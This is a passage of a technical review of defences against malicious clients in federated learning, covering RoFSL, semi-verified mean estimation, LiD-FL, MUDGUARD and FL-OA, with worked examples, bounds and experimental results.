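*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* describes this failure as a trap. The server's training moves the model into a region that suits the server's data. The honest clients' updates would move it out again, but the filter rejects them because they now point away from the direction of the server's training. The model is then trained only on the server's data, so it stays in that region.

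For example, suppose a model has one parameter $w$, and the clients' loss is lowest at $w=1$ but the server's is lowest at $w=0$. If training starts at $w=-1$, raising $w$ reduces both losses, so honest updates pass the angle filter. Once $w$ is between 0 and 1, raising it still reduces the clients' loss but increases the server's. The filter then rejects every honest update, and the server moves the model back towards 0.

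The loss filter always drops half of the updates, however low the scores are. In the example, the clients can therefore keep pushing $w$ up while the server pushes it down. If both losses are equally curved and both sides take equally small steps, $w$ settles near $1/(1+\gamma)$, which is 0.91 for $\gamma=0.1$ and 0.5 for $\gamma=1$. Mismatch still causes an error, but it can't make the filter reject every update. However, the filter also has to accept half of the updates when all of them are malicious.

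In a real network, the changes that suit the clients' data and the server's data are rarely exact opposites, which may be why small weights did no harm. A larger weight draws the model closer to the server's solution and makes a conflict more likely. This doesn't explain why accuracy recovered to 82.92% at a weight of 2, and the paper gives no reason for it.

Perhaps surprisingly, this collapse did not occur without attackers when the clients' data differed more. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and a weight of 1, the angle filter still reached 83.68%. Clients whose data differ more send updates in more directions, so some may always pass the filter and keep the model from staying stuck.

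The problem is worse when some clients are malicious. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 and 30% malicious clients, accuracy was 35.56% at a weight of 1, compared with 84.39% for the loss filter.

### When training on mismatched data helps

RoFSL's training step comes from a method designed for honest clients. In *Federated Learning with Server Learning*, Mai, La and Zhang (2022) worked out when this training helps. They also published a journal article on the method, *A Study of Enhancing Federated Learning on Non-IID Data with Server Learning* (2024).

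Let $F$ be the loss on the clients' pooled data, and let $L$ limit how fast its gradient can change. If the server takes one step of size $\eta$ on its own data, the clients' loss changes by at most

$$-\eta\,\langle\nabla F,\nabla f_s\rangle+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\,\|\nabla f_s\|^2$$

This is negative, so the step is certain to help, if

$$2\,\langle\nabla F,\nabla f_s\rangle>L\eta\,\|\nabla f_s\|^2$$

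The two gradients must therefore point less than 90 degrees apart, and the step must be small enough. The server's data don't have to match the clients' data for this to hold. Early in training, almost any sensible change improves the model on both datasets. Near the clients' best model, $\nabla F$ is small while $\nabla f_s$ may still be large, so the server's steps can make the model worse on the clients' data. In the one-parameter example, the condition fails between 0 and 1, where the angle filter also gets stuck.

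In the long run, the method minimises $F+\gamma f_s$ instead of $F$. Where the gradient of this sum is zero, $\nabla F=-\gamma\nabla f_s$, so

$$\|\nabla F\|=\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,\|\nabla F-\nabla f_s\|$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, the remaining gradient of the clients' loss is 9% as long as the difference between the gradients of the clients' and server's losses. With $\gamma=1$, it is 50% as long, and if the server trained alone to its own optimum, it would be 100% as long. RoFSL's results on CIFAR-10 fit this. In tests with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and no attackers or filter, accuracy fell from 71.40% without server training to 71.06% at a weight of 0.1 and 67.68% at a weight of 2.

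Server training helps by counteracting the differences among clients. In Mai and colleagues' analysis, $G^2$ bounds the average squared distance between one client's gradient and the pooled gradient, and $\bar\xi^2$ bounds the squared distance between the server's gradient and the pooled gradient. Their convergence bound implies that server training helps when $\bar\xi^2$ is small compared with $G^2$ and $\gamma$ is not too large. A reference dataset can therefore help if it is much more representative than a typical client's data, even if it is imperfect. They give the example of a car manufacturer whose test vehicles cover more varied conditions than any one customer's car.

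They also compared server data from different sources, without attackers. The clients held CIFAR-10 images, with only two classes each.

| Server's data | Accuracy after 1,000 rounds | Rounds to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 504 STL-10 images | 57.6% | 339 |
| 720 STL-10 images | 58.4% | 333 |
| 250 images from a few clients | 58.5% | 238 |
| 500 images from a few clients | 61.4% | 203 |

FedDyn, a method for non-IID clients that uses no server data, reached 57.8% but needed 502 rounds to get to 50%. So the STL-10 images sped up training but did not improve the final model much. Images from the clients' own collection were considerably more useful, since 250 of them did slightly better than 720 from STL-10.

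### Missing comparisons in the RoFSL experiments

RoFSL has no similar comparison, because none of its tests used matched reference data. With both the filter and server training, it lost 6 points on EMNIST and 23 on CIFAR-10 when the share of malicious clients rose from zero to 60%. We can't tell how much of that loss better reference data would have prevented. We can't infer it from the comparison by Mai and colleagues either, because their server only learned from its data and did not use them to reject clients.

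The attacks were also simple. The malicious clients did not adapt to RoFSL, and the tests did not include Min-Max, Min-Sum, or the attacks designed for Krum and the trimmed mean. Attacks of this kind caused many of the failures in the experiments with FLTrust and FedGraM.

The reported variation is also hard to interpret. Several results for runs stuck in the trap have a deviation of 0.00, although each result is an average over three runs. Independent runs are very unlikely to end at exactly the same accuracy, so the deviations may measure variation between rounds rather than between runs.

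*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* leaves a convergence proof for RoFSL to future work. It argues that the earlier condition is easier to meet under attack, because malicious clients make the updates more varied, so the mismatch between the server's data and the clients' data looks small by comparison. This makes it plausible, but not certain, that the server's training helps. The earlier analysis doesn't cover malicious clients, because they violate its assumptions that differences among clients are bounded and that every client's loss belongs in the objective.

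### Learning from server data without judging clients

In the table on the trap, training on the mismatched images without a filter lowered accuracy by 0.3 points at a weight of 1. Also using them for the angle filter lowered it by another 24 points. The clients' next updates can partly correct anything unsuitable that the model learns from the server's data, but a filter that relies on the same data may reject those corrections.

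Two other schemes only learn from the server's data and don't even need labels. In FEDAUX, which Sattler, Korjakow and colleagues (2021), in *FEDAUX*, tested without malicious clients, the server first uses unlabelled images to train the layers that extract features. Each client then trains a small classifier to distinguish its own data from some of the server's images. For any image $x$, this classifier gives a certainty score $s_i(x)$, which is high if the image resembles the client's data. In each round, the server combines the clients' raw predictions $f_i(x)$ on its images,

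$$\frac{\sum_i s_i(x)\,f_i(x)}{\sum_i s_i(x)}$$

and after converting the result to probabilities, trains a new global model to reproduce it. This is called distillation.

Sattler and colleagues trained models for CIFAR-10 with eight collections as server data. When almost all of each client's images came from one class, the best accuracy over 100 rounds was 76.8% with STL-10, 71.8% with dog pictures and 43.7% with house-number photographs. Ordinary distillation, without the first training stage or the certainty scores, reached between 26% and 30%. Even house numbers helped to classify animals and vehicles, though much less than images similar to CIFAR-10's did. The gap was smaller when the clients' data were similar to one another, with 88.5% for STL-10 and 81.6% for house numbers.

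FEDAUX would be easy to attack, however, because the clients supply the certainty scores. If nine honest clients each report a score of 0.1 for an image and a malicious one reports 1, the malicious client gets 53% of the weight.

The second scheme, *DART* (Bekdache and Shanbhag, 2025), instead aims for robustness to noisy, blurred or snowy images, and it too assumes honest clients. Every 200 rounds, the server copies the global model and trains the copy on unlabelled images from another collection. The training combines a distillation loss, which keeps the copy's predictions close to the original model's, with a consistency loss, which has ten times the weight and makes the copy's predictions agree for an image and two distorted versions of it.

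The clients held CIFAR-10 images. A test of the two parts gave these accuracies:

| Training on the server | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.58% | 75.09% |
| Distillation loss only | 93.46% | 75.36% |
| Consistency loss only | 19.24% | 17.53% |
| Both | 92.08% | 80.79% |

Without the distillation loss, the model loses most of what it learned from the clients, probably because the easiest way to give consistent answers is to give nearly the same answer to every image. With both parts, it made little difference whether the server used 50,000 images from CIFAR-100 or from Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. But when the clients' data differed most, adding DART to plain averaging lowered average accuracy on clean images from 49.0% to 43.0%, though results varied too much between runs to be sure of the effect.

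Bekdache and Shanbhag also prove a limit on the harm that mismatch can do. On the clients' data, the copy's error rate is at most

$$R_{\text{original}}+\theta(\tau)+\frac{2}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}+\frac{d}{2}$$

Here $R_{\text{original}}$ is the original model's error rate, and $\theta(\tau)$ is the share of server images for which the original's two highest class probabilities differ by at most $\tau$. The term $\delta$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on the server's images. The last term, $d$, measures how different the server's images are from the clients'. The bound holds for $0 < \tau \le 1$. If the copy reproduces the original's predictions exactly on the server's images and the original is always confident there, the copy's error rate can exceed the original's by at most $d/2$.

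But the bound starts from the original model's error rate. If malicious clients have already taught the global model to confuse sixes and threes, the distillation loss trains the copy to do the same.

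## Semi-verified mean estimation: using trusted data only where clients' updates leave doubt

The filters described so far use the reference data to decide which clients to believe. Another approach relies on the clients wherever their updates agree and uses the reference data only for what remains uncertain. It comes from a statistical problem that Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant called semi-verified learning in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), which is how to combine a large dataset that may be mostly fake with a small verified one. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) turned the approach into a defence for federated learning. Zhao and Wan published an earlier version under the same title in 2023.

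### Why the server needs verified data

In each round, $m$ clients send gradients $g_1,\dots,g_m$. At least a share $\alpha$ of the clients are honest, and honest gradients come from a distribution with mean $\nabla F$, the gradient the server needs to estimate. The server also computes a reference gradient $g_0$ on its own examples.

Without $g_0$, no method can identify the right mean once honest clients are no longer a majority. Charikar and colleagues point out that attackers who make up half of the clients can send gradients distributed exactly like the honest ones but shifted by a fixed amount. If only 20% of clients are honest, the attackers can make four shifted copies, which leaves five equally plausible clusters. A method could return all five means as a list (list-decodable learning), but it would need other information to choose among them.

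However, the attackers can't create doubt in every direction. The centres of five clusters differ in at most four independent directions, and in a model with thousands of parameters they are the same in all the others. The server therefore needs verified data only for those few directions.

### The algorithm

1. The server discards gradients longer than $m^{1/3}$. This step mainly simplifies the proof, and Liu and colleagues say that it may be unnecessary in practice.
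2. It computes the mean $\bar g$ and the covariance matrix $V$ of the remaining gradients. The eigenvectors of $V$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them.
3. If the $p$-th largest eigenvalue is at least a threshold $\lambda_c$, the gradients vary too much in too many directions. The server gives each client the score

$$\tau_i=\big\|P\,V^{-1/2}(g_i-\bar g)\big\|^2$$

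   where $P$ projects onto the $p$ directions with the largest variance. This is the client's squared distance from the mean along those directions, measured in standard deviations. The server removes client $i$ with probability $\tau_i/\tau_{\max}$, where $\tau_{\max}$ is the highest score, and returns to step 2.
4. Otherwise it stops filtering and combines the two sources:

$$\hat g=P\,g_0+(I-P)\,\bar g$$

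The server doesn't use the reference gradient until step 4, so mismatched reference data can't make the filter reject an honest client within a round, although it can in Zeno++ and RoFSL.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the true gradient is (2, 1) and four of the nine clients are honest, sending (2, 0), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (3, 1). Four malicious clients send the same gradients with 6 subtracted from the first component, so their mean is (−4, 1). A fifth malicious client sends (−1, 19). The server uses $p=1$ and $\lambda_c=10$ and skips step 1.

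The variance starts at 8.4 along the first component and 32.4 along the second, so the server scores clients along the second. The server will certainly remove the client that sent (−1, 19), while each of the others has less than a 4% chance of removal. If the others all stay, the variance becomes 9.5 along the first component and 0.5 along the second, and the filter stops.

The two remaining clusters give different values for the first component, 2 and −4, but the same value, 1, for the second. If the reference gradient is (1.7, 2.5), the server takes the first component, 1.7, from it and the second, 1, from the clients.

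| Estimate | Value | Distance from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine clients | (−1, 3) | 3.61 |
| Average after filtering | (−1, 1) | 3.00 |
| Reference gradient alone | (1.7, 2.5) | 1.53 |
| Combination | (1.7, 1) | 0.30 |

Half of the clients that pass the filter here are malicious. The proof allows for more, since it guarantees only that honest clients make up at least a share $\alpha/2$ of those that remain. This is enough because the variance outside the $p$ chosen directions is now below $\lambda_c$. If a share $s$ of the gradients has a mean at distance $D$ from the overall mean, the variance along the line between the two means is at least $sD^2$. With $s=\alpha/2$, the squared distance between the honest mean and the overall mean is therefore at most $2\lambda_c/\alpha$ outside the chosen directions.

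### The bounds

Let $d$ be the number of parameters, $n$ the number of examples per client and $|D_0|$ the number of reference examples. Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper bound on the variance, in any direction, of the gradient on a single example. If the malicious clients are a random subset of all clients, the theorem requires

$$p>\frac{8}{\alpha},\qquad \lambda_c>\frac{32\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac{2d}{\alpha m}\Big)$$

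and guarantees that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-\nabla F\|^2\le\frac{3\sigma^2p}{|D_0|}+\frac{15\lambda_c}{2\alpha}+\delta_m$$

where $\delta_m$ shrinks faster than any power of $1/m$. The first term is the noise in the components taken from the reference data, and the second comes from the client average.

If $m$ is at least of order $d/\alpha$ and the server chooses $p$ and $\lambda_c$ well, the expected error is at most a constant times

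$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{|D_0|}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

A stronger attacker inspects all the honest gradients before choosing which to replace. The honest gradients that remain may then be unrepresentative, and $1/\sqrt n$ becomes $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. Liu and colleagues expect real attacks to fall between these two cases.

They also prove a minimax lower bound, which limits what any method can achieve in the worst case. For every method there is a distribution and an attack for which the error is at least

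$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{|D_0|}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

with a probability of about one half when there are many honest clients. The same change from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ applies to the stronger attacker. The algorithm is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. The lower bound holds only if $|D_0|/n$, rounded up, is at most

$$\frac{\ln(d/4)}{2\alpha\,(\ln(2/\alpha)+1)}$$

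Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because a server with enough matched data could ignore the clients altogether.

FLTrust's error floor is proportional to $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$. The semi-verified method takes only $p$ components from the reference data, so its bound has $\sqrt{p/|D_0|}$ instead. With 100,000 parameters, 100 reference examples and 20% honest clients, $\Delta_1$ in FLTrust's floor was about $60\sigma_1$, while the square root of the first term above is about $1.1\sigma$. But the new bound also has a second term that only the clients' data can reduce. The method's convergence theorem again assumes a bowl-shaped loss, but it avoids the gap in FLTrust's proof because the gradient error it allows doesn't grow with the gradient.

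Some dependence on dimension remains, because the number of clients $m$ must grow with the number of parameters $d$. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that they have no good bound when $d$ is much larger than $m$. The constants are also large, so with 20% honest clients, 100 examples per client, 50 reference examples and ten clients per parameter, the guarantee is better than the one for the reference data alone only above about 1,300 parameters and 13,000 clients.

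### Experiments with matched data

Liu and colleagues tested the method on linear regression with 20, 50 or 100 parameters. Each of the 500 clients had 100 examples, and the server had 50 reference examples. Malicious clients sent random noise or reversed the sign of their gradients. The baselines included training on the reference data alone, a filter that averages the gradients closest to the server's own, and a version of Zeno with the first-order score from Zeno++, but not FLTrust.

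With 80% malicious clients, the new method was about as good as the two filters at 20 parameters, began to do better at 50 and was clearly better at 100. With 20% malicious clients, it was comparable or better. In Zhao and Wan's earlier tests, where 70% of clients were malicious and sent noise, the older methods no longer converged properly at 100 parameters or more, but the new method still worked.

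Theory also predicts that the advantage depends on dimension. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, studied samples with different, known probabilities of being corrupt. For Gaussian data in one dimension, they proved that an optimal method can simply discard samples above some level of corruption. The squared error is of order

$$\min_t\Big(\frac{1}{N(t)}+t^2\Big)$$

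where $N(t)$ is the number of samples whose probability of corruption is at most $t$. With 50 verified samples and any number of others that are 80% corrupt, using only the verified ones gives 0.02, while using all of them gives at least 0.64. In one dimension, attackers can cast doubt on everything there is to estimate, so mostly corrupt data add nothing.

On MNIST, the clients trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, and the server had 50 reference images. The new method again did best overall, and its lead was larger when 80% of clients were malicious than when 20% were.

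The theorem can't explain this result. The network has 25,450 parameters, so with 500 clients and 80% of them malicious, the theorem bounds the squared error at about $5{,}100\sigma^2$, which is looser than the $509\sigma^2$ bound from the reference data alone. The regression tests also used $p=5$ with 80% malicious clients, although the theorem requires $p>40$.

The small value of $p$ may have worked because the attacks were simple. Reversed gradients differ from honest ones mainly along one line, and independent noise has no preferred direction. An attacker who knew the algorithm could form clusters that differ in more than five directions. The server would then take some of the doubtful components from the client average, unless the filter removed enough of the attackers.

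### What happens when the reference data don't match

The proofs do not cover mismatched reference data. Liu and colleagues assume that every example, on the server and on the clients, comes from one distribution, which also rules out non-IID clients. Charikar and colleagues define verified data as samples from the target distribution. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) does the same for Gaussian data with a known spread. In that setting, the number of trusted examples needed for any chosen accuracy doesn't depend on the dimension, though the untrusted dataset must be extremely large. Liu and colleagues also used matched data in their experiments.

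The effect of mismatch on the algorithm nevertheless follows from its last step. What follows is an inference, not a result from these papers. Let $F_0$ again be the expected loss on the distribution that the reference data come from, and let $b=\nabla F_0-\nabla F$ be the bias. Then

$$\hat g-\nabla F=P\,(g_0-\nabla F_0)+P\,b+(I-P)(\bar g-\nabla F)$$

For a given model, neither $P$ nor $\bar g$ depends on the reference data. The noise in $g_0$ therefore still averages out to zero. If the reference examples' gradients have the same variance bound as before, the upper bound gains just one term:

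$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-\nabla F\|^2\le\frac{3\sigma^2p}{|D_0|}+3\,\mathbb{E}\,\|P\,b\|^2+\frac{15\lambda_c}{2\alpha}+\delta_m$$

The part of the bias outside the $p$ chosen directions has no effect. In the two-dimensional example, the reference gradient was wrong by 1.5 in the second component, but the server took that component from the clients. The error therefore did not matter, whether it came from noise or mismatch.

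If the bias pointed in a random direction unrelated to the chosen subspace, on average $p/d$ of its squared length would enter the estimate. For the MNIST network, with $p=41$ and $d=25{,}450$ parameters, this is 0.16% of the squared length, or about 4% of the length. The method should therefore tolerate mismatch best when the clients have similar data and agree on the components that the reference data get wrong.

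Non-IID clients make this less likely. The server always uses the reference data for the $p$ directions in which the clients' updates vary most, even when every client is honest. If clients hold different classes, those are the directions that distinguish the classes, and reference data that lacks a class is biased in the same directions.

In the toy model with one honest client per digit, all three gradients lie in a plane, with a variance of 1/3 in each of its two directions. With $p=2$ and a threshold above 1/3, the server keeps all three clients but uses only its own data to estimate the mean along both directions. If that data has no threes, the estimate equals the server's own biased gradient, although the honest gradients average to zero. FLTrust moved half as far in the direction of that biased gradient, and BR-DRAG three quarters as far.

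### How attackers can bring the bias in

Even sign flipping can make the reference data's bias matter, because it creates doubt along the honest gradient. In the earlier example of reversed training, nine honest clients send (1, 0), one attacker sends (−1, 0) and the reference data give (−0.6, 0.8). All the variance, 0.36, lies along the first component. If $p=1$ and $\lambda_c$ is above 0.36, the filter keeps the attacker and the server takes the first component from its own data. The result is (−0.6, 0), which points the wrong way even though 90% of the clients send updates in the right direction. A lower threshold would remove the attacker, but it could also remove honest clients whose data differ.

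An attacker who can guess the direction of the bias can do more harm. Suppose the true gradient is again (2, 1), but the reference data give (2, 4). If the honest and malicious clusters differ only in the first component, the server takes that component from the reference data and gets (2, 1), which is correct. If the malicious cluster is instead at (2, −5), the second component is in doubt, so the server takes that one from the reference data. It then gets (2, 4), which contains the full bias even though the attacker sent nothing close to that value.

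Choosing the cluster nearest to the reference gradient, (2, 4), would be safer in this case, because that gradient is closer to the honest cluster at (2, 1) than to the malicious one. But an attacker who also knew the size of the bias could place a cluster at (2, 4).

The proofs assume that the attacker knows nothing about the reference data, and Zhao and Wan show why this assumption is needed. An attacker who knows $g_0$ can replace half of the honest gradients $g_i$ with their mirror images, $2g_0-g_i$. The two clusters are then equally far from $g_0$, so the server can't use the reference data to tell which one is honest.

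This secrecy may be hard to maintain during training. The server sends out a new model every round, and the change from the previous model depends on $Pg_0$. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the algorithm and all the honest gradients, so the attacker can estimate the rest of the calculation and work out roughly what the reference data contributed. If the mismatch persists from round to round, the attacker could more easily learn the direction of the bias and then create doubt in that direction.

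A smaller $p$ would expose fewer components to the bias but leave more directions in which malicious clients could shift the average. The theorem requires $p$ to exceed $8/\alpha$, so the server must rely on its own data for more components as the share of honest clients falls.

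## Defences that replace the matched dataset: LiD-FL, MUDGUARD, FL-OA and generated data

The semi-verified method needs reference data to choose among several plausible answers, and even FedGraM needs one example per class. LiD-FL and MUDGUARD need no server data because the server never has to make such a choice. In FL-OA, an outside auditor holds the reference data, and several other schemes generate their own.

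### LiD-FL: a list of models and a vote

In *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2025), the server keeps a list of $q$ global models instead of one. Each round has four steps.

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random. The client trains the model on its own data and returns an update.
2. The server adds the resulting model to the list and also keeps the old version, so the list now has $q+1$ models.
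3. It sends the whole list to every client. Each honest client measures every model's loss on its own validation data and votes for the best one. Malicious clients vote as they like.
4. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

After the last round, each client tests the remaining models on its own data and uses the one it prefers.

The list must be long enough for the honest clients' votes to protect one model. If a share $\gamma$ of the clients is honest, $q$ must be at least $1/\gamma$, rounded down. Suppose 14 of 35 clients are honest, so $\gamma=0.4$ and $q=2$. If all 14 vote for the same model, the attackers have 21 votes to split between the other two models, so one of those gets at most 10. The server removes that model and keeps the one the honest clients voted for.

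The server therefore needs a lower bound on the share of honest clients. If only 10 of the 35 clients are honest and the list still holds two models, the attackers can give 12 votes to one bad model and 13 to another, and the server then removes the good one.

LiD-FL replaces matched server data with the assumption that the honest clients' data all come from one distribution, so that these clients mostly agree on which model is best. If their data differ, their votes can split. For example, one candidate model might work for every class, while another, supplied by an attacker, is excellent on cats and dogs but useless on everything else. Of the 14 honest clients, eight have mostly cats and dogs and vote for the attacker's model, and six vote for the general one. The attackers can then use seven of their 21 votes to put a third, useless model ahead of the general model, and the server removes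 the general model. Liu and colleagues leave clients with differing data to future work.

### How fast LiD-FL learns

The convergence theorem covers bowl-shaped losses. Let $\mu$ and $L$ bound the curvature as in FLTrust's theorem, and let $\delta$ be the chance that a vote goes wrong in any one round. After $T$ rounds, the best model on the list has an expected excess loss of at most

$$e^{-\frac{\mu\gamma(1-\delta)}{Lq}T}\,\big(F(w_0)-F(w^*)\big)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\approx\frac{q\,(4\eta L+\sigma^2)}{2\mu\gamma}$$

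Here $\eta$ is the clients' error in measuring a model's loss, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their gradients. The floor $\varepsilon$ depends on the clients' validation data, just as FLTrust's floor depends on the reference dataset.

Progress is slow because a round is sure to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client. The probability of that is $\gamma/q$, which is 20% with 40% honest clients and a list of two models, and 4% with 20% honest clients and a list of five.

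The guarantee also needs more clients than the theorem gives, because the proof drops a square from the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a count of independent events falls far from its expected value. Suppose 40% of clients are honest, each has a 98% chance of measuring a given model's loss accurately, and we accept a 10% risk of at least one wrong vote in 2,000 rounds. Restoring the square raises the required number of clients from about 115 to about 1,060.

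Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL against six attacks on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes. The 35 clients had similar data, and 21 of them were malicious. LiD-FL's lowest accuracy was 71% with a convolutional network and 55% with logistic regression. Plain averaging, a limit on the length of updates, and two kinds of median each fell to 2% or less in the worst case, about chance level.

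LiD-FL wasn't always the most accurate defence. When attackers sent random noise, limiting the length of updates gave 78% accuracy with the convolutional network, compared with 71% for LiD-FL. LiD-FL's accuracy also depended on how the attackers voted. In the main tests they voted for the worst model. When they voted at random among all models except the best, LiD-FL's lowest accuracy with the convolutional network fell to 60%.

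These figures are for the model on the final list with the highest average accuracy on the clients' test data. A real client would choose a model using only its own data and might do slightly worse. The main tests also don't include any scheme that uses server data, so they don't show how much accuracy LiD-FL loses by not using it.

### MUDGUARD: a separate model for each group

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides clients into groups with similar updates and gives each group its own model. If the honest clients' group contains no attackers, those clients get a good model, even though the servers don't know which group is honest.

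MUDGUARD uses several servers so that none of them sees an individual update. Each client adds noise to its gradient for privacy, keeps only the sign of each element and splits the signs into encrypted shares, one per server. The servers work on the shares together, but a minority of them can't reconstruct the signs even if they collude.

1. They compare every pair of clients. If $p$ of the $d$ signs differ, the cosine similarity is $1-2p/d$.
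2. Each client now has a row of similarities, one for every client including itself. The servers compute the distance between each pair of rows.
3. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, joins clients whose rows are at most $\alpha=1$ apart, directly or through a chain of neighbours. It labels isolated clients as noise.
4. The servers average the updates within each group and return the result to its members.

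Comparing whole rows magnifies small differences. Suppose there are 40 honest and 60 malicious clients, and the cosine between two clients is 0.4 if they belong to the same group and 0.2 if they belong to different groups. The rows of two honest clients are 0.85 apart, so DBSCAN joins them. The rows of an honest and a malicious client are 2.28 apart, because they differ by at least 0.2 in each of the 100 entries.

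### What keeps attackers out of the honest group?

A theorem in *MUDGUARD* states that attackers and honest clients end up in different groups if $\alpha<\sqrt2$. But the proof assumes that each sign in a malicious update is an independent coin flip. Such an update has a cosine of about 0 with every other update, so its row is at least $\sqrt2$ from any other row. The proof therefore covers attackers who send random noise, but not those who coordinate or imitate honest clients.

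MUDGUARD's defence against imitators relies on an update usually having to differ from the honest ones to do damage. Wang and colleagues tested this with an adaptive backdoor attack that balances the backdoor's strength against its distance from an honest update. Attackers who stayed close enough to join the honest group had almost no effect, while those who strengthened the backdoor ended up in a separate group.

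Honest clients must also resemble one another. If two of them have a cosine similarity of $s$ and are equally similar to everyone else, their rows are $\sqrt2\,(1-s)$ apart. With $\alpha=1$, DBSCAN joins them directly only if $s$ is at least 0.29, which corresponds to about 65% of their signs agreeing. This requirement replaces matched server data, and an honest client with rare data may not meet it. In the tests with random noise, the servers seem to have averaged the isolated attackers together, so an isolated honest client might receive the same useless average.

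Early in training, groups also mix honest clients with label flippers and some other attackers. Their models have not yet diverged, so they send similar updates. Wang and colleagues report that this mixing slows training but corrects itself later.

### MUDGUARD's results and cost

The tests used 100 clients, divided as in the FLTrust experiments with $q=0.5$. The baseline is plain averaging over the honest clients alone, which is the best a perfect filter could achieve with averaging. The last column gives MUDGUARD's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks.

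| Dataset | Malicious clients | Honest clients alone | MUDGUARD, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60% | 97.7% | 95.2% |
| MNIST | 90% | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60% | 78.3% | 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 75.5% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 56.2% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 48.9% | 45.0% |

MUDGUARD stays within about four percentage points of the comparison, even with 90% malicious clients. The hardest attack to stop was the edge-case backdoor, which on MNIST teaches the model to read sevens written in an unusual style as ones. It succeeded 2.3% of the time with 60% malicious clients and 9.3% of the time with 90%. The second figure is above the 0–5% range given in the paper's abstract.

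Under label flipping on MNIST, the accuracy of the attackers' own group fell to almost 0% because its model had learned the flipped labels. This also confirms an earlier prediction about accuracy below chance.

On MNIST, MUDGUARD was roughly three points less accurate than FLTrust, which had a server dataset. That is a small loss for a server that has no matched data. The encryption is a larger drawback. With a reduced version of ResNet-18, a round took 48 seconds and 5.9 GB of communication, compared with 24 seconds and 0.76 GB for ordinary federated learning. Most of this overhead comes from protection against malicious servers. If every server follows the protocol, the servers' work adds only 1.3 seconds and 35 MB.

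MUDGUARD suits participants who want a model for themselves, such as a group of hospitals. A phone company that wants to ship one model to all its customers would still have to find out which group was honest. It would have the same problem with LiD-FL's list.

### FL-OA: the auditor still needs matched data

In FL-OA, the server forwards the client updates to an outside auditor, which holds the reference dataset and does the scoring and rescaling that the server does in FLTrust. The server then averages the results with FLTrust's formula.

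The scores differ from FLTrust's in one respect. For each client, the auditor looks only at the 30% of parameters that seem most important. If $u_j$ is the client's change to parameter $j$ and $m_j$ is the median size of that change across clients, the importance is

$$I_j=|u_j|+\frac{\big|\,|u_j|-m_j\,\big|}{m_j+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The auditor sets the client's other changes to zero before computing the cosine. Zhang and colleagues argue that cosines over all parameters separate honest from malicious updates poorly in large networks.

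Attackers can exploit this selection because the formula ignores signs. Suppose a model has ten parameters, and the auditor and all honest clients change each of them by 1. An attacker changes three parameters by 1.1 and the other seven by −1. The auditor selects the three larger changes and gives the attacker a score of 0.55, the same as an honest client's. But the server applies the whole update, which has a cosine of −0.36 with the reference update. FLTrust would have given this attacker a score of zero. The experiments did not include an attack designed to exploit the selection rule.

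FL-OA also changes how clients train, to make honest updates more alike. Each client computes one gradient at its current parameters and another after a small step in the direction that increases the loss, then combines the two. This favours solutions where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the loss. A correction term offsets the client's past drift away from the global model.

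Neither change brings the auditor's data closer to the clients' data. The convergence theorem has the same form as FLTrust's and also assumes that both datasets come from one distribution, so it does not cover a mismatch.

### FL-OA with skewed data

The auditor's data in the experiments came from the same collection as the clients' data, but not always with the same class proportions. When the data varied most between clients (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), the experimenters divided CIFAR-10 into 101 uneven parts and gave one to the auditor. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the auditor had 382 images, 79% of them from one class. The table shows accuracy in this setting, with half of the clients malicious in the last three rows. Neurotoxin limits malicious changes to selected parameters, and Focused-Flip reverses half of the signs.

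| Attack | FLTrust | FL-OA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 34.4% | 63.0% |
| Neurotoxin | 64.0% | 72.1% |
| Focused-Flip | 59.8% | 68.0% |

FLTrust's 74% accuracy without an attack is surprising, because in the original experiments it fell to chance level on CIFAR-10 with a similarly skewed reference dataset. Here the auditor had nearly four times as many images, including a few from every class, and the network and training settings also differed. The proportion of each class in the reference dataset evidently doesn't determine on its own whether FLTrust collapses.

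FL-OA's advantage comes mostly from the changes to the clients' training. On CIFAR-100, with half of the clients sending noise and the same uneven data, FL-OA reached 39.4% accuracy. Removing both training changes lowered this to 29.3%, while having the auditor use all parameters lowered it only to 35.6%. When 70% of clients were malicious and used Focused-Flip, FL-OA still reached 61.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.7% when the server averaged the updates without an audit.

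In a harsher test, each client had only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the auditor had either two or all ten. Accuracy was below 60% in both cases, even without an attack. Since giving the auditor all ten classes did not fix this, differences among the clients must account for much of the loss. Running plain averaging in the same setting would show how much the audit itself reduced accuracy.

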